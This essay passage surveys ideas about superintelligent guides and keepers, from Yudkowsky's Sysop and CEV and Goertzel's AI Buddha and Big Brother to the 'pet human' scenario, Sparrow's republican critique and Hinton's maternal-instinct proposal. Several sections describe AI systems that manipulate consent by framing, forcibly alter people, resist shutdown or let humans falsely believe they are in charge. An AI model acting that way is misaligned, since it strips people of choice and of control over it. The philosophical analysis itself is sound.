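The woman's request breaks neither rule, and she has plenty of material. Yudkowsky cites a design by Drexler for a mechanical computer that would do 10²¹ operations a second per kilogram, and gives 10¹⁷ a second as an upper estimate for the human brain. Ten brains' worth of computing would therefore need about a gram. Computing power is not the same as intelligence, but a lack of hardware would not delay her. Yudkowsky's description of the Sysop includes no waiting period and no test of whether people understand what they are asking for, so she could presumably have her wish by tomorrow.

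The ban on altering people without permission might slow down someone who asks the Sysop to make her ten times as intelligent. Suppose the upgrade would make her lose interest in her friends, and she doesn't know this when she asks. If the Sysop interprets the ban strictly, she hasn't agreed to that change, so it must warn her or raise her intelligence in steps small enough that she can foresee the effects of each. A rule meant to stop people from harming one another could then also require gradual augmentation. If the Sysop interprets the ban loosely, her permission covers everything that follows from the upgrade.

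Yudkowsky touched on this problem in his notes on a passage in *Diaspora*. Egan imagines a citizen who goes mad and suffers for ages because nobody may intervene without consent, which the citizen's mind is too damaged to give. Next to the word "consent" Yudkowsky wrote "defined how?", and he asked why the citizen had not authorized help in advance. Before the upgrade, the woman could similarly tell the Sysop to restore her if she stopped caring about certain people. But her more intelligent self might object after the upgrade, and the Sysop would have to decide which of the two had the right to give it orders.

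Yudkowsky called people who chose to remain human, with twentieth-century technology, "pedestrians", a term he took from someone who went by "Debbie the Roboteer". Pedestrians are slow and get rained on, but they have rights, and nobody may run them over. He thought it would be fair for them to inherit the Earth if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Counting the Sun, that share is about three millionths, so about 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough.

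The Sysop would stay on Earth too, as unobtrusively as possible, to make sure that no pedestrian built a private hell or absorbed the others. People who object to having any master will not care how seldom it acts. Yudkowsky wanted a friendly AI to act when it saw someone dying involuntarily, but also not to alter people without their permission. The obvious way to respect both principles is to ask a pedestrian who is dying against her will whether she wants help. So someone who asks for nothing may still receive offers, and Stiegler's heroine became immortal by accepting offers.

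### Goertzel's three values

Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, worried less about preserving humans. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, used "Transcension" for a fundamental change in life and mind brought about by technology, whether it came fast or slowly. He wanted a principle to guide what came afterwards, and arrived at one by repairing simpler ones:

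1. **Happiness.** An AI could try to maximize happiness, but it might then fill the universe with a single endless wave of pleasure and leave no minds or people in it.
2. **Happiness and growth.** Growth here means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, so unchanging bliss no longer qualifies. But the AI could still painlessly remove unhappy or unproductive people and put better minds in their place.
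3. **Happiness, growth and choice.** The AI now has a reason to help existing people instead of replacing them. They may even choose to be unhappy or to stagnate.

Goertzel called the third version Voluntary Joyous Growth. Its three values can conflict, so the AI has to weight them. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI sides with the one whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth in the universe.

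The weights matter a great deal. In an invented example, a man refuses an upgrade. Leaving him alone scores 2 for happiness, 1 for growth and 5 for choice, while upgrading him by force scores 5, 6 and 0.

| | Leave him alone | Upgrade him by force |
|---|---|---|
| All three values count equally | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 6 + 0 = 11 |
| Choice counts double | 2 + 1 + 10 = 13 | 5 + 6 + 0 = 11 |

If the values have equal weight, the AI upgrades him, and if choice counts double, it leaves him alone. Goertzel did not fix the weights. He considered a version in which choice always comes first and the other values only settle conflicts, but noticed that everyone might then retire to a private video game and refuse to grow for all eternity. He counted this against it and preferred the more flexible version. Voluntary Joyous Growth therefore gives nobody a firm right to refuse, because other considerations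 may outweigh a person's "no", which would be final under the Sysop.

Under this principle, all three values should favor the woman who wants to be ten times as intelligent, because she has chosen to grow. The exceptions are if the change would make her miserable or take resources from somebody with a better use for them. Nothing in the principle favors waiting until next year. Her neighbor who wants no change is less secure. Goertzel said that the AI would respect the choices of people who stayed human and include them in its calculation, but he doubted that anyone could guarantee those people life on Earth as it is.

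Goertzel thought that people who wanted to announce such a future could lie and promise the guarantee anyway, persuade others that the rewards were worth the risk, or go ahead against most people's will. He chose persuasion. He was more candid than most writers on the subject, though he was asking people who want no part in the change to accept its risks for the sake of those who do.

### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

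Goertzel used the name "AI Buddha" for a future in which an AI guided by Voluntary Joyous Growth rewrites itself repeatedly and becomes vastly superintelligent. He wanted to build the three values into how the AI thought as well as teach them to it. He suggested giving it parts dedicated to studying and simulating other minds, so that respect for those minds would be part of its structure. He guessed that abstract principles would be more likely to survive repeated rewriting than specific rules such as "Be nice to humans", and proposed testing this on simple self-modifying AIs.

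The alternative was "AI Big Brother", an AI somewhat smarter than humans whose job is to keep the human condition roughly as it is. It would not try to improve itself. It would watch everyone, perhaps by scanning brains worldwide, and stop anybody from developing dangerous technology. Within those limits, life could be very good, with less hunger and disease, longer lives, and small city-states where like-minded people lived as they pleased. The AI and selected scientists could slowly study more radical changes and make them only if the AI and the vast majority of humans agreed.

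Big Brother would have to turn the woman down. One of its tasks is to prevent the creation of minds that could compete with its own, and it is only a bit smarter than a human, so she would probably overtake it if she became ten times as intelligent. Because Big Brother does not grow, it can stay in charge only by stopping everyone else from growing. The Sysop can be more generous because it stays far more intelligent than everyone it upgrades.

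In Goertzel's Big Brother scenario, a person who asks for nothing has a better life, as long as he doesn't do research on AI. Goertzel imagined that in extreme cases the AI might forcibly alter the brains of researchers determined to start a singularity, even though the arrangement was meant to keep people as they are.

Goertzel leaned toward AI Buddha but thought it riskier than Big Brother. He recommended quick and careful research on AIs less capable than humans, to find out whether self-modifying minds tend to become megalomaniacs. If they do, he argued, people should build Big Brother, and if the danger looks acceptable, they should build AI Buddha as fast as they can. This plan is sensible, but the behavior of weak AIs may be a poor guide to that of a superintelligence. Goertzel admitted that such experiments would be of limited value, because a Transcension makes earlier expectations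 obsolete.

### What people would want if they knew more

Goertzel also criticized Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should be "humane", meaning what humans wish they were. Most people wish for some things that he thought undesirable, such as belief in God. He objected to asking instead what people would wish if they were wiser, because somebody would then need a standard of wisdom.

Three months later, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to get that standard from people themselves. He began with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands over box A and sees no problem has not helped Fred much. Fred chose box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting Fred's volition.

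To work out the volition of humanity as a whole, the AI would start with what it knows about people's minds and extrapolate, which means predicting how their wishes would change under certain conditions:

1. **They know more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
2. **They think faster or better.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes finds the simpler method that another week of thought would have shown them.
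3. **They are more the people they wish they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but really he just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to grow out of it. The AI leaves the killing out of his volition.
4. **They have grown up farther together.** The AI predicts how people would influence one another, since nobody grows up alone in a padded cell.
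5. **The AI looks for agreement.** It counts wishes on which people converge, and takes account of how strongly they hold them. A firm wish of 10% of humanity might balance a weak and confused preference of 60%.
6. **The method applies to itself.** The AI asks which of their desires people would want it to count, and whether they would prefer a different method or no such AI at all.

Steps 3 and 6 are Yudkowsky's best answer to Goertzel's objection, because the standards used to judge people are ones those people hold or would come to hold. The problem partly remains, because the programmers still have to write the first version of the method, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that different first versions might lead to different final ones.

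The extrapolation takes place in the AI's model, so the extrapolation itself need not change anyone, whatever the AI later does with its predictions. The AI could predict what a person would think after a million years of growth and leave the actual person as she is. If the model were detailed enough, it might be a person too, which would raise the same difficulty as den Otter's slow copies.

Yudkowsky measured this by what he called distance. A volition is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it once somebody explained it, at medium distance if they would agree only after a long education, and at long distance if they would find it incomprehensible. The greater the distance, the less the AI should push people toward what their extrapolated selves want. He gave the example of people whose remote future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons nobody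 alive can grasp. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it.

Future selves would therefore be much better at stopping changes than at starting them. If the AI applied this rule to augmentation, it would help most readily with changes that people could understand beforehand. Each change could help a person understand somewhat more, so she might go as far as she liked in steps. Two days after writing this, however, Yudkowsky decided that such rules should not bind the AI from the start, because they might make it too hard to replace a poor first design. He now saw them as rules humanity might choose to live under, so the plan does not settle how fast or how far anyone changes.

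The woman therefore gets no definite answer, because the AI would have to work out what humanity's extrapolated wishes imply for requests like hers, and nobody can know the result beforehand. Yudkowsky does suggest an answer for the worst case. In his example, a genie explains to Fred that his wish will kill him, then grants it because Fred angrily insists. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. So if tenfold intelligence by tomorrow would destroy the woman, her insistence would not justify granting it. In 2001 a Sysop could have treated her permission as sufficient, but by 2004 permission based on a mistake was no longer enough.

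### The helper that takes over

A helper that may overrule mistakes could end up running people's lives. Yudkowsky had in mind Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people from all harm and distress and care nothing for their liberty. He traced this kind of disaster to programmers who give an AI a short list of moral principles. He pictured human values as a long sum,

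*U*(*x*) = *U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + … + *U*₂₄₅(*x*),

in which *x* is a possible state of the world and each term is one of the things people care about. An AI that received only the first ten terms would sacrifice the other 235 whenever this brought a small gain in the ten, and liberty might be number eleven. Goertzel had made a similar diagnosis of Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*. Its robots, he said, value happiness infinitely and human will not at all.

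Even if the AI got the whole sum right, it would still have to decide how often to step in. Yudkowsky suspected that people would prefer it to set a few background rules and leave the details of their lives alone. These rules would be something like facts of nature. One such fact at present is that people grow old, weaken and die, and he wanted nearly the opposite. The rules should be few and simple enough that people could learn them all in a reasonable time and plan around them. One rule, for example, might be that no mind can change faster than its owner can follow. The woman would then face a limit that applied to everyone, as gravity does, and nobody would be judging her particular request.

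Such a rule would still be paternalistic, and she would have had only a tiny part in making it. But people can resent a guardian's decision about them in a way they do not usually resent gravity. A rule they can predict also leaves them free to arrange the rest of their lives.

### A guide that can produce the consent it predicts

All these plans give some weight to what people choose, and all of them involve a mind that understands people extremely well. Yudkowsky described a point in an AI's growth, which he called the Bayesian boundary, after which it can predict everything its programmers might tell it. Their actual words then add nothing to what it knows. This leads to an objection:

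1. The guide can predict how the woman will answer any version of its offer.
2. She might accept if it talks about what she could discover, and refuse if it talks about her friends.
3. The guide has to put the offer in some way, and even saying nothing has a predictable result.
4. So by choosing how to put the offer, the guide chooses her answer.

Her "yes" would then be poor evidence that she, and not the guide, had made the decision.

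Yudkowsky dealt with the crudest version of this, in which an AI that aims to satisfy people as much as possible might find it easiest to alter their brains until they are satisfied. He wanted the AI's respect for consent to veto that. But the veto applies only to altering someone's brain without consent, and the woman's guide could get her consent just by talking to her. Its good intentions don't help much either. A guide with no lust for power might sincerely believe that she would be better off with ten times the intelligence, and its kindness would then give it a motive to choose the words that will get her to agree.

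Yudkowsky came closer to an answer when he proposed that, past the boundary, the AI should follow a predicted instruction if the programmers would have given it for valid reasons. By that standard, the guide should ask why the woman would say yes as well as whether she would. His later idea of "spread", which covers cases where a volition is unpredictable or could go either way, suggests a test. If the woman would accept under one honest description and refuse under another, she has no settled wish for the guide to carry out. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where people had not yet made up their minds, and a guide that did so would give her both descriptions and more time.

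This is a good use of the guide's ability to predict, since a human adviser usually cannot tell how much a client's answer depended on the wording. But the guide also decides which descriptions count as honest, so the woman is relying on the mind she might want protection from. Yudkowsky knew that a program's name does not guarantee what it does. He remarked that somebody could give the title "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

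Goertzel's plans run into the same difficulty on a larger scale. He suggested that Big Brother might be a "global brain", which would gather the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into deeper ones and feed these back for people to think about. The same AI would need the agreement of the vast majority of people before it allowed a Transcension, but by then it would have been supplying them with ideas for years.

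However, he also wanted researchers to present their findings to the public and educate as many people as possible before anyone built either kind of AI. No mind could yet predict everybody's answer at that stage, so agreement would be better evidence of what people want. But people would be agreeing only to build the AI. The woman who wants ten times her intelligence asks for it after the AI exists, and she has to ask the guide.

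## Humans kept as pets

Leitl hoped that people who refused to change would find someone among the transformed to look after them, an arrangement much like a dog's with its owner. In the pet human scenario, superintelligences keep humans safe and comfortable but dependent, and humans have no power over their own lives. Unlike the plans for a transition guide, this future could come about without anyone designing it, because superintelligences happened to like having humans around.

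### From Butler to the Singularity Summit

*History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves, begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines could replace humans as the dominant agents on Earth. Butler thought humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off tame than wild. He expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to build and repair them. That reason no longer holds once machines can build and repair themselves, as Good's ultraintelligent machine could.

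Most later writers take the comparison from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, with "incalculable" powers within months of that. Darrach then raised the case of a computer that runs the economy or the nuclear defenses and puts its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky said that humans might never get control back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, adding, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

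In context, life as a pet was the best that people could hope for after a disaster. Minsky also said that nobody could simply switch off a system that defends a country, because that would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and the Russians were only about three years behind.

Darrach is an imperfect source. His article calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and Minsky later said it misquoted his forecast of three to eight years. McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field, attributes the robot's fame to "some scurrilous publicity". Minsky also liked to exaggerate. Horgan writes in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that in 1993 a former associate of Minsky's asked Horgan not to use an outrageous remark unless Minsky said it three times. The quotation has also changed in retelling. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Minsky as saying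 in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", so the outcome he had called lucky becomes one that people will not get. He may well have said something like it, but a joke in an interview is weak evidence of what he expected.

In a 1994 essay excerpted in Afflictor's *Marvin Minsky*, Minsky imagines people augmenting their brains and eventually replacing them entirely, so there might be no unaltered humans left to keep as pets.

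Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told *Omni* magazine in 1987 that he could picture a time when humans would be to robots what dogs are to humans. People often quote him as adding that he was rooting for the machines. Ross Quillian, one of Darrach's interviewees, had earlier said that if humans and machines could not work together and he had to choose a side, he would be loyal to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose. Like Moravec, both men cared more about intelligence than about who had it.

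*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports on the second Singularity Summit, where about 600 people met in San Francisco. According to Bailey, they considered, among other questions, whether a superintelligence would keep humans as pets or turn the whole Earth, including people, into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

The speakers gave him reasons to doubt that anyone would end up as a pet. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs would try to use resources efficiently and acquire more of them, which could make the AIs dangerous competitors. Keeping humans as pets would use up some of those resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to add so much computer intelligence to themselves that they would become the superintelligences.

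Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, imagined that everyone might have a super-smart assistant to help them make good moral choices. Bailey wondered whether he could ignore the suggestions of an assistant that smart. Someone who could never ignore them would be living much like a pet, even though nothing had seized control of him. Minsky described the temptation to defer to such programs in a 1983 afterword to Vinge's *True Names*, quoted by Longterm Wiki. He thought people would want ever more powerful programs partly to avoid working out their own desires, and that people offered three wishes by a genie might use the first to ask what they wanted most.

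### What a keeper might do with people

Writers mean different things by the pet comparison. In the mildest version, the keepers leave people as they are. This can be benevolent if the people prefer it, like Yudkowsky's pedestrians, who could ask for an upgrade at any time. It is much harder to call benevolent if someone longs to grow and the keepers refuse because they enjoy humans in their original state.

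Even keepers who wanted to change nothing would face large decisions about people's lives. Suppose they cure aging and the population grows by 1% a year. In a thousand years, eight billion people would become

8,000,000,000 × 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 170 trillion.

Long before then, someone would have to limit births or find much more room. If the keepers make that choice without asking the humans, they are acting like owners who have a dog neutered, even if their reasons are good.

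Preserving people as they are also preserves their mistakes. At the 2007 summit, Bailey reports, Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine the values that ancient Greeks might have given an AI. Bailey concluded that such an AI would have vetoed a civilization that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. A keeper that preserves humanity as it was in 2030 could likewise prevent whatever people might otherwise have learned by 2300.

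In a darker version, the keepers breed or alter people to suit themselves, as people did with dogs. Breeding can work quickly. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began selecting silver foxes for tameness in 1959, and by the twentieth generation about a third of the pups were eager for human company. Keepers of humans would not need cages or even a plan. Suppose that half of all people have some trait the keepers enjoy, that children always inherit it, and that slightly better treatment leads people with the trait to have 10% more children than everyone else. After 25 generations, those with the trait outnumber the rest by

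1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8 to 1,

or more than nine people in ten. Real traits are less simple than this, but the example shows that mild favoritism could remake humanity in about six centuries without anyone being forced to do anything.

Direct alteration is faster. In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", protective robots lobotomize the humans who resist (Muehlhauser 2012). The operation presumably ends the patients' complaints, so their contentment afterwards does not justify it. A kind keeper might make some changes that please both parties, such as curing a disease that also made people unpleasant to be around. But a keeper that changes people *because* the result suits it better is using them, and breeding also rules out consent, since the people it would change do not exist yet.

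In the third possibility, which is closer to uplift, a keeper becomes fond of a particular human and enhances that person step by step. The Extropians discussed the same idea in 1999, with humans as the keepers and animals as the pets. One member called uplifting animals a natural extension of the instincts that lead people to have pets. Leitl agreed. He also wanted to create creatures from Irish myth, then temporarily "downlift" himself to play with them as an equal, and was curious how small the gap between creator and creatures could become. Daniel Ust preferred to start with existing animals, using mutagens and artificial selection.

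Nobody in this exchange meant the animals any harm, but all their plans start from what the uplifter would enjoy. Leitl's equality lasts until he decides to go back up. A human whose keeper felt this way might be uplifted a long way and then no further, because the keeper had lost interest or liked the person best at that stage. The keeper would not have to recognize any grounds the person had for complaint.

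Teachers and guardians also have far more knowledge and power than the people in their care, and nobody calls a schoolchild a pet. Three tests separate the cases:

| | Can they refuse? | Can they leave? | Can they grow into an equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pet** | No | Only by running away | No |
| **Ward**, such as a child with a guardian | Not yet, but a court can overrule the guardian | Yes, at a fixed age | Yes |
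| **Pupil**, such as an adult learning the violin | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the violin |

The tests do not include kindness. An owner may love a dog more than a bored teacher likes a pupil. Under these tests, a favored human could also move from one row to another. If the keeper lets a human stop the process, leave and eventually become its equal, the human is a pupil and the keeper is no longer an owner.

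### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote the best-known depiction of humans living happily among superior machines. In his Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, immensely intelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where people live. The people have no money and no need to work. They live for centuries and can alter their bodies at will. In the first novel, one of the Culture's enemies fights it because he thinks its people have let their machines rule them.

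People can leave the Culture freely. Individuals emigrate, and a whole faction broke away when it disagreed with the Culture's vote for war. Refusing is usually safe too, but not always. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a champion game player into accepting a mission, and he believes he is escaping a scandal of his own making. The end of the book reveals that the drone was working for the organization that wanted him to go. This illustrates the problem with a guide that can bring about the consent it predicts, and it happens in a society that almost everyone in it considers free.

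The Culture does worst on the third test. Its technology could surely enlarge a human mind, yet hardly anybody in the novels tries to become a Mind's equal. Yudkowsky wrote about this in his December 2008 essay "Amputation of Destiny". He complained that the Minds do everything important so much better that humans cannot be the main characters in their own civilization, though he did not claim that the Culture's people were miserable. He wanted the first superintelligence not to be a person, so that humanity would not have to grow up in the shadow of one.

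Banks had already addressed part of this in *Look to Windward* (2000), where a composer asks the Mind that runs the world he lives on whether it could write music like his. The Mind says it could, then describes climbers who struggle for days up a mountain and find people picnicking at the summit who came by aircraft. The climbers knew about the aircraft and chose to climb. Similarly, people kept playing chess after computers began to beat the world champion.

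This defense works well for anything people do for its own sake, but less well for work they do because it needs doing. A doctor who sits up all night with a sick child wants the child to recover, and would feel foolish to learn that a machine in the next room could have cured the child in a second. The doctor would have to let the machine do it and find some other purpose. Defenders can reply that most people in history had no influence on it, and many had full lives anyway. But those people belonged to a species that made its own decisions, and their descendants might have taken part. In the Culture, people's descendants won't take part in the decisions that shape history unless they become something like Minds.

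Yudkowsky's objection is therefore mostly about the third test. If any citizen could choose to grow into a Mind over a few centuries, those who stayed human would have chosen a quiet life, and it would be hard to say that anyone had amputated their destiny. Having that choice would not settle whether they were free in the meantime.

### Sparrow's argument about kind masters

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that they would not be. He draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that has nothing to do with the American party, and in particular on Philip Pettit. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the one who interferes to take account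 of the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. Sparrow applies this to a friendly superintelligence:

1. Freedom requires more than an absence of interference. It has to be robust, so that it would not vanish if someone powerful changed their mind.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in any human choice, and humans could not stop it.
3. If it is friendly, it doesn't want to interfere against their interests. But only its own wishes prevent it.
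4. So people act as they like at its pleasure, as a dog has the run of the house.
5. So they are unfree, however well it treats them.

Sparrow thinks that listening to people is only half of what a government must do for them to be free. It must also lose power if it fails to convince them, and citizens must be able to overthrow it as a final check. Sparrow therefore sees only some merit in the objection that a friendly AI would ask people what they wanted and then do it, as a civil service carries out a parliament's decisions. Such an AI would listen, but nobody expects humans to be able to overthrow a superintelligence.

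Another objection is that the makers might guarantee the AI would never turn on people. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that never *will* want to harm humanity from one that *cannot*. The first still leaves people at its mercy, while the second might preserve their freedom. But he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also fix its idea of people's interests, which might come to differ from their own.

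That last point brings Sparrow unexpectedly close to Yudkowsky's idea of a few background rules. If a superintelligence has no will of its own and only applies such rules, perhaps nobody is dominating anyone. But someone chose the rules, and a mistake in them would be as hard to resist as a tyrant.

Sparrow's standard may also be too strict. Any large enough group could enslave any single person if all its members wanted to, and the army of a democracy could overthrow the government. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that for such reasons republican freedom is impossible. If everyone is already unfree in this sense, living under a kind superintelligence would not take away a freedom they had. But an army can overthrow a government only if many people agree to it, and each of them might refuse, while a single superintelligence would need no one's cooperation.

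Pettit's "eyeball test" is a practical sign of freedom in which citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer. Sparrow notes that an AI is unlikely to have eyes and that looking into its security cameras won't reassure people. He expects people to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying how it will react.

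The Culture's citizens would probably pass this test, since they joke and argue with the Minds and are sometimes rude to them. But the test is reliable only if people know fairly accurately how they stand with others, and a superintelligence could be friendly or skillful enough to make its dependents feel like its equals. Vinge imagined successors who let unaltered humans believe they were in charge, and such people could pass the test while being wrong about their position.

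Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, a concern for freedom gives us strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it. He would like people to regard building AI as they regard building chemical or biological weapons. His conclusion assumes that freedom from domination is worth more than what a kind superintelligence could provide, but a person dying of cancer might accept a master who could cure it. And if someone is going to build a superintelligence regardless, the choice is between kind and unkind masters, so the work on friendliness that Sparrow criticizes matters a great deal. Sparrow dismisses the view that people will invent anything they can, but his proposal would still require an effective ban.

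### A right to grow

Someone who accepts most of Sparrow's argument might still hope that augmentation could make people free. If people are unfree because they are so much weaker than the superintelligence, then a right to become as strong as it is would give them a way out, whether or not they used it. Similarly, an employee who could easily find another job has less to fear from the boss than one who could not, even if both stay for thirty years.

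The comparison works only if the way out does not depend on the boss. If the superintelligence grants the right, carries out the augmentation and decides any disputes about it, the right lasts only as long as the superintelligence likes. Sparrow's third step applies to it as much as to any other favor. A slave whose master has promised freedom is better off than one without a promise, but is still a slave until the master keeps it. In Spanish Cuba, some enslaved people could have their price fixed and buy their freedom in instalments, and a town official was supposed to take their side. The arrangement was often unjust, but it was better than a private promise because someone other than the owner guaranteed it.

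It is hard to find such an official for a superintelligence. There are a few candidates:

- **Other superintelligences.** Several of them might watch one another and protect anyone whose keeper broke its word. Humans would then depend on the whole group staying honest, and its members would have more to gain from dealing with one another than from defending a human.
- **People who have already grown.** Once some humans were the superintelligence's equals, they could insist that it let others follow. But somebody has to be first and go through the process with no such ally, and those who have grown may lose interest in the rest.
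- **The superintelligence's design.** Its makers could try to build it so that it cannot refuse. This is the guarantee that Sparrow doubts anyone could provide.

The right must also extend to full equality with the superintelligence. A Sysop would let people become superintelligent but stay ahead of them to keep the peace. Anyone it upgraded would be safer from other people and far more capable, but would still live at its mercy, which on Sparrow's account makes them a very intelligent pet.

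Letting everyone catch up also carries a risk, because an equal might misuse its power. Each person who escapes dependence therefore removes some protection from everyone who has not. Those who chose to stay human could end up with a thousand masters instead of one. A right to grow would be most useful to people who wanted to use it. It would help the others only if the new equals restrained one another, as citizens do, and did so on behalf of people too weak to take part.

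### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed a gentler comparison at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested that researchers try to give AIs something like maternal instincts, so that they would care about people even after becoming far more powerful. He thought most such AIs would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they would not want people to die. He admitted he did not know how to build such an instinct technically.

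Comparing the keeper to a mother improves on comparing it to a dog owner in one respect, because a mother's care does not depend on her baby being useful or charming, while owners choose dogs that please them. A keeper with a mother's attitude would have less reason to breed people for its own convenience.

However, a baby hardly controls its mother. She comes when it cries only because she already cares whether it is hungry. The baby has no power of its own, so it is in the same position as someone with Sparrow's kind master. Relatives, neighbors and courts can also step in when a mother fails, but there might be nobody to do so if a superintelligence failed.

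The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton soon afterwards. She thought his framing was wrong and wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton, whose first concern was survival, could answer that people have to survive to have dignity.

A baby, which is a ward in the terms of the table above, also grows up, and a good mother would not keep her child an infant forever even if she could. If Hinton's comparison extends to the whole of childhood, the AIs would want people to grow until they no longer needed looking after, but if it covers only the first few months, people would remain babies permanently. Maternal instinct alone might not determine which of these happens, since human parents who love their children can also find it very hard to let them go.

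### Would the arrangement last?

The sources so far mostly concern whether life as a pet would be good. In a 2025 forum dispute, one participant doubted whether it would even be stable. He thought people could at best hope to be house pets, with owners of varying quality who would probably breed them to be more pleasing, and he did not regard this as success.

He worried about the owners' circumstances as much as their feelings. A family may love its dog, but the dog has no say in where they live, and if they can earn a living only by moving to a city where the good apartments forbid pets, they have to give it up. Superintelligences would have their own goals and difficulties. They could copy and change themselves, so they would probably evolve, and keeping humans happy would be a luxury that some of them would have the resources for. He compared people's prospects with those of *Homo erectus*,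 which was intelligent but had to compete for resources with smarter relatives and died out. Chimpanzees and gorillas survive in small numbers, partly because they competed less directly with humans and partly because people would be sad to lose them.

Even a small expense could matter over a long enough time. Suppose that two groups of superintelligences start out equal and one of them keeps humans, which slows its growth by a tenth of a percent a year. After ten thousand years its size relative to the other group is

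0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about one part in 22,000. The humans are not necessarily in danger at that point. Their keepers may be richer than ever, and a small country can live safely beside a large one. The trouble comes if the larger group wants what the smaller group has, or if the keepers begin to wonder what their hobby is costing them.

A benevolent superintelligence with no rivals would avoid this pressure, but the participant thought it was just as likely to fail horribly, because people who have permanently given away all their power cannot hold anyone to a bargain. Another participant replied that this was a reason not to build one until people knew vastly more, perhaps after augmenting human intelligence. The first also wanted a halt, but he compared superintelligence to a diagnosis of terminal cancer and valued a halt simply because each year of it gave people another year of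 life.

There is a more basic reason to doubt that the arrangement would last. People who wanted loyal companions bred dogs from wolves, because dogs give them more of what they like at less risk. A superintelligence that enjoyed humans for their conversation or affection could presumably design something that provided more of both and needed fewer resources. To go on keeping humans, it would have to care about these particular creatures for their own sake. Many owners care about their dogs in that way and still make every decision for them. But a human, unlike a dog, could ask to learn and grow, and a keeper that cared about the person would need a good reason to refuse.

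## Does gradual change keep the person and their consent intact?

If the keeper lets a human grow as far and as fast as she likes, she would probably choose small steps, because they seem safer. Stiegler's heroine did so, and Atkins recommended it to the Extropians. In the 2000s, academic philosophers took up the same scenarios and asked what small steps protect. Gradual change might help her survive the change, stay attached to what she now cares about, or make a decision that is more truly her own, but it does not help equally with all three.

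### Connection and continuity

Much of the discussion starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguished two relations between a person now and a person later. They are psychologically *connected* to the extent that direct links hold between them, as when the later person remembers what the earlier one did, carries out her plans and still has her character. They are psychologically *continuous* if an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them, even when few direct links are left. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually fades with time, while continuity lasts as long as the chain is unbroken.

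A puzzle from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, written in 1785, shows why the difference matters. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, becomes an officer who captures an enemy flag, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, but the general remembers only capturing the flag and has forgotten the flogging. If memory is what makes someone the same person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. In Parfit's terms, the general is continuous with the boy but not closely connected to him.

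Gradual augmentation could put anyone in the position of Reid's general. Each stage closely resembles the one before, so continuity never breaks, but the posthuman at the end may have little in common with the original human. Parfit thought it could be reasonable to care less about a future self with only weak connections to one's present self. On that view, there may be no moment when the human dies, but she may also have less and less reason to look forward to the later stages.

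### The same hundred steps in both directions

The best-known philosophical case for gradual change comes from David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind, in a 2010 paper on the singularity that was later excerpted as *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014). He begins with a problem for methods that scan a brain and destroy it. Suppose a machine scans a man named Dave without harming him and starts up a digital version, DigiDave. BioDave, who still has the old body, would naturally claim Dave's possessions and friends, and DigiDave would seem to be a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

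Gradual replacement seems to avoid this difficulty:

1. Each month a surgeon replaces 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do exactly the same job.
2. Replacing 1% of a brain does not turn its owner into somebody else.
3. So the patient after each month is the same person as the patient the month before.
4. If A is B and B is C, then A is C.
5. So the patient after 100 months, whose brain is all silicon, is Dave.

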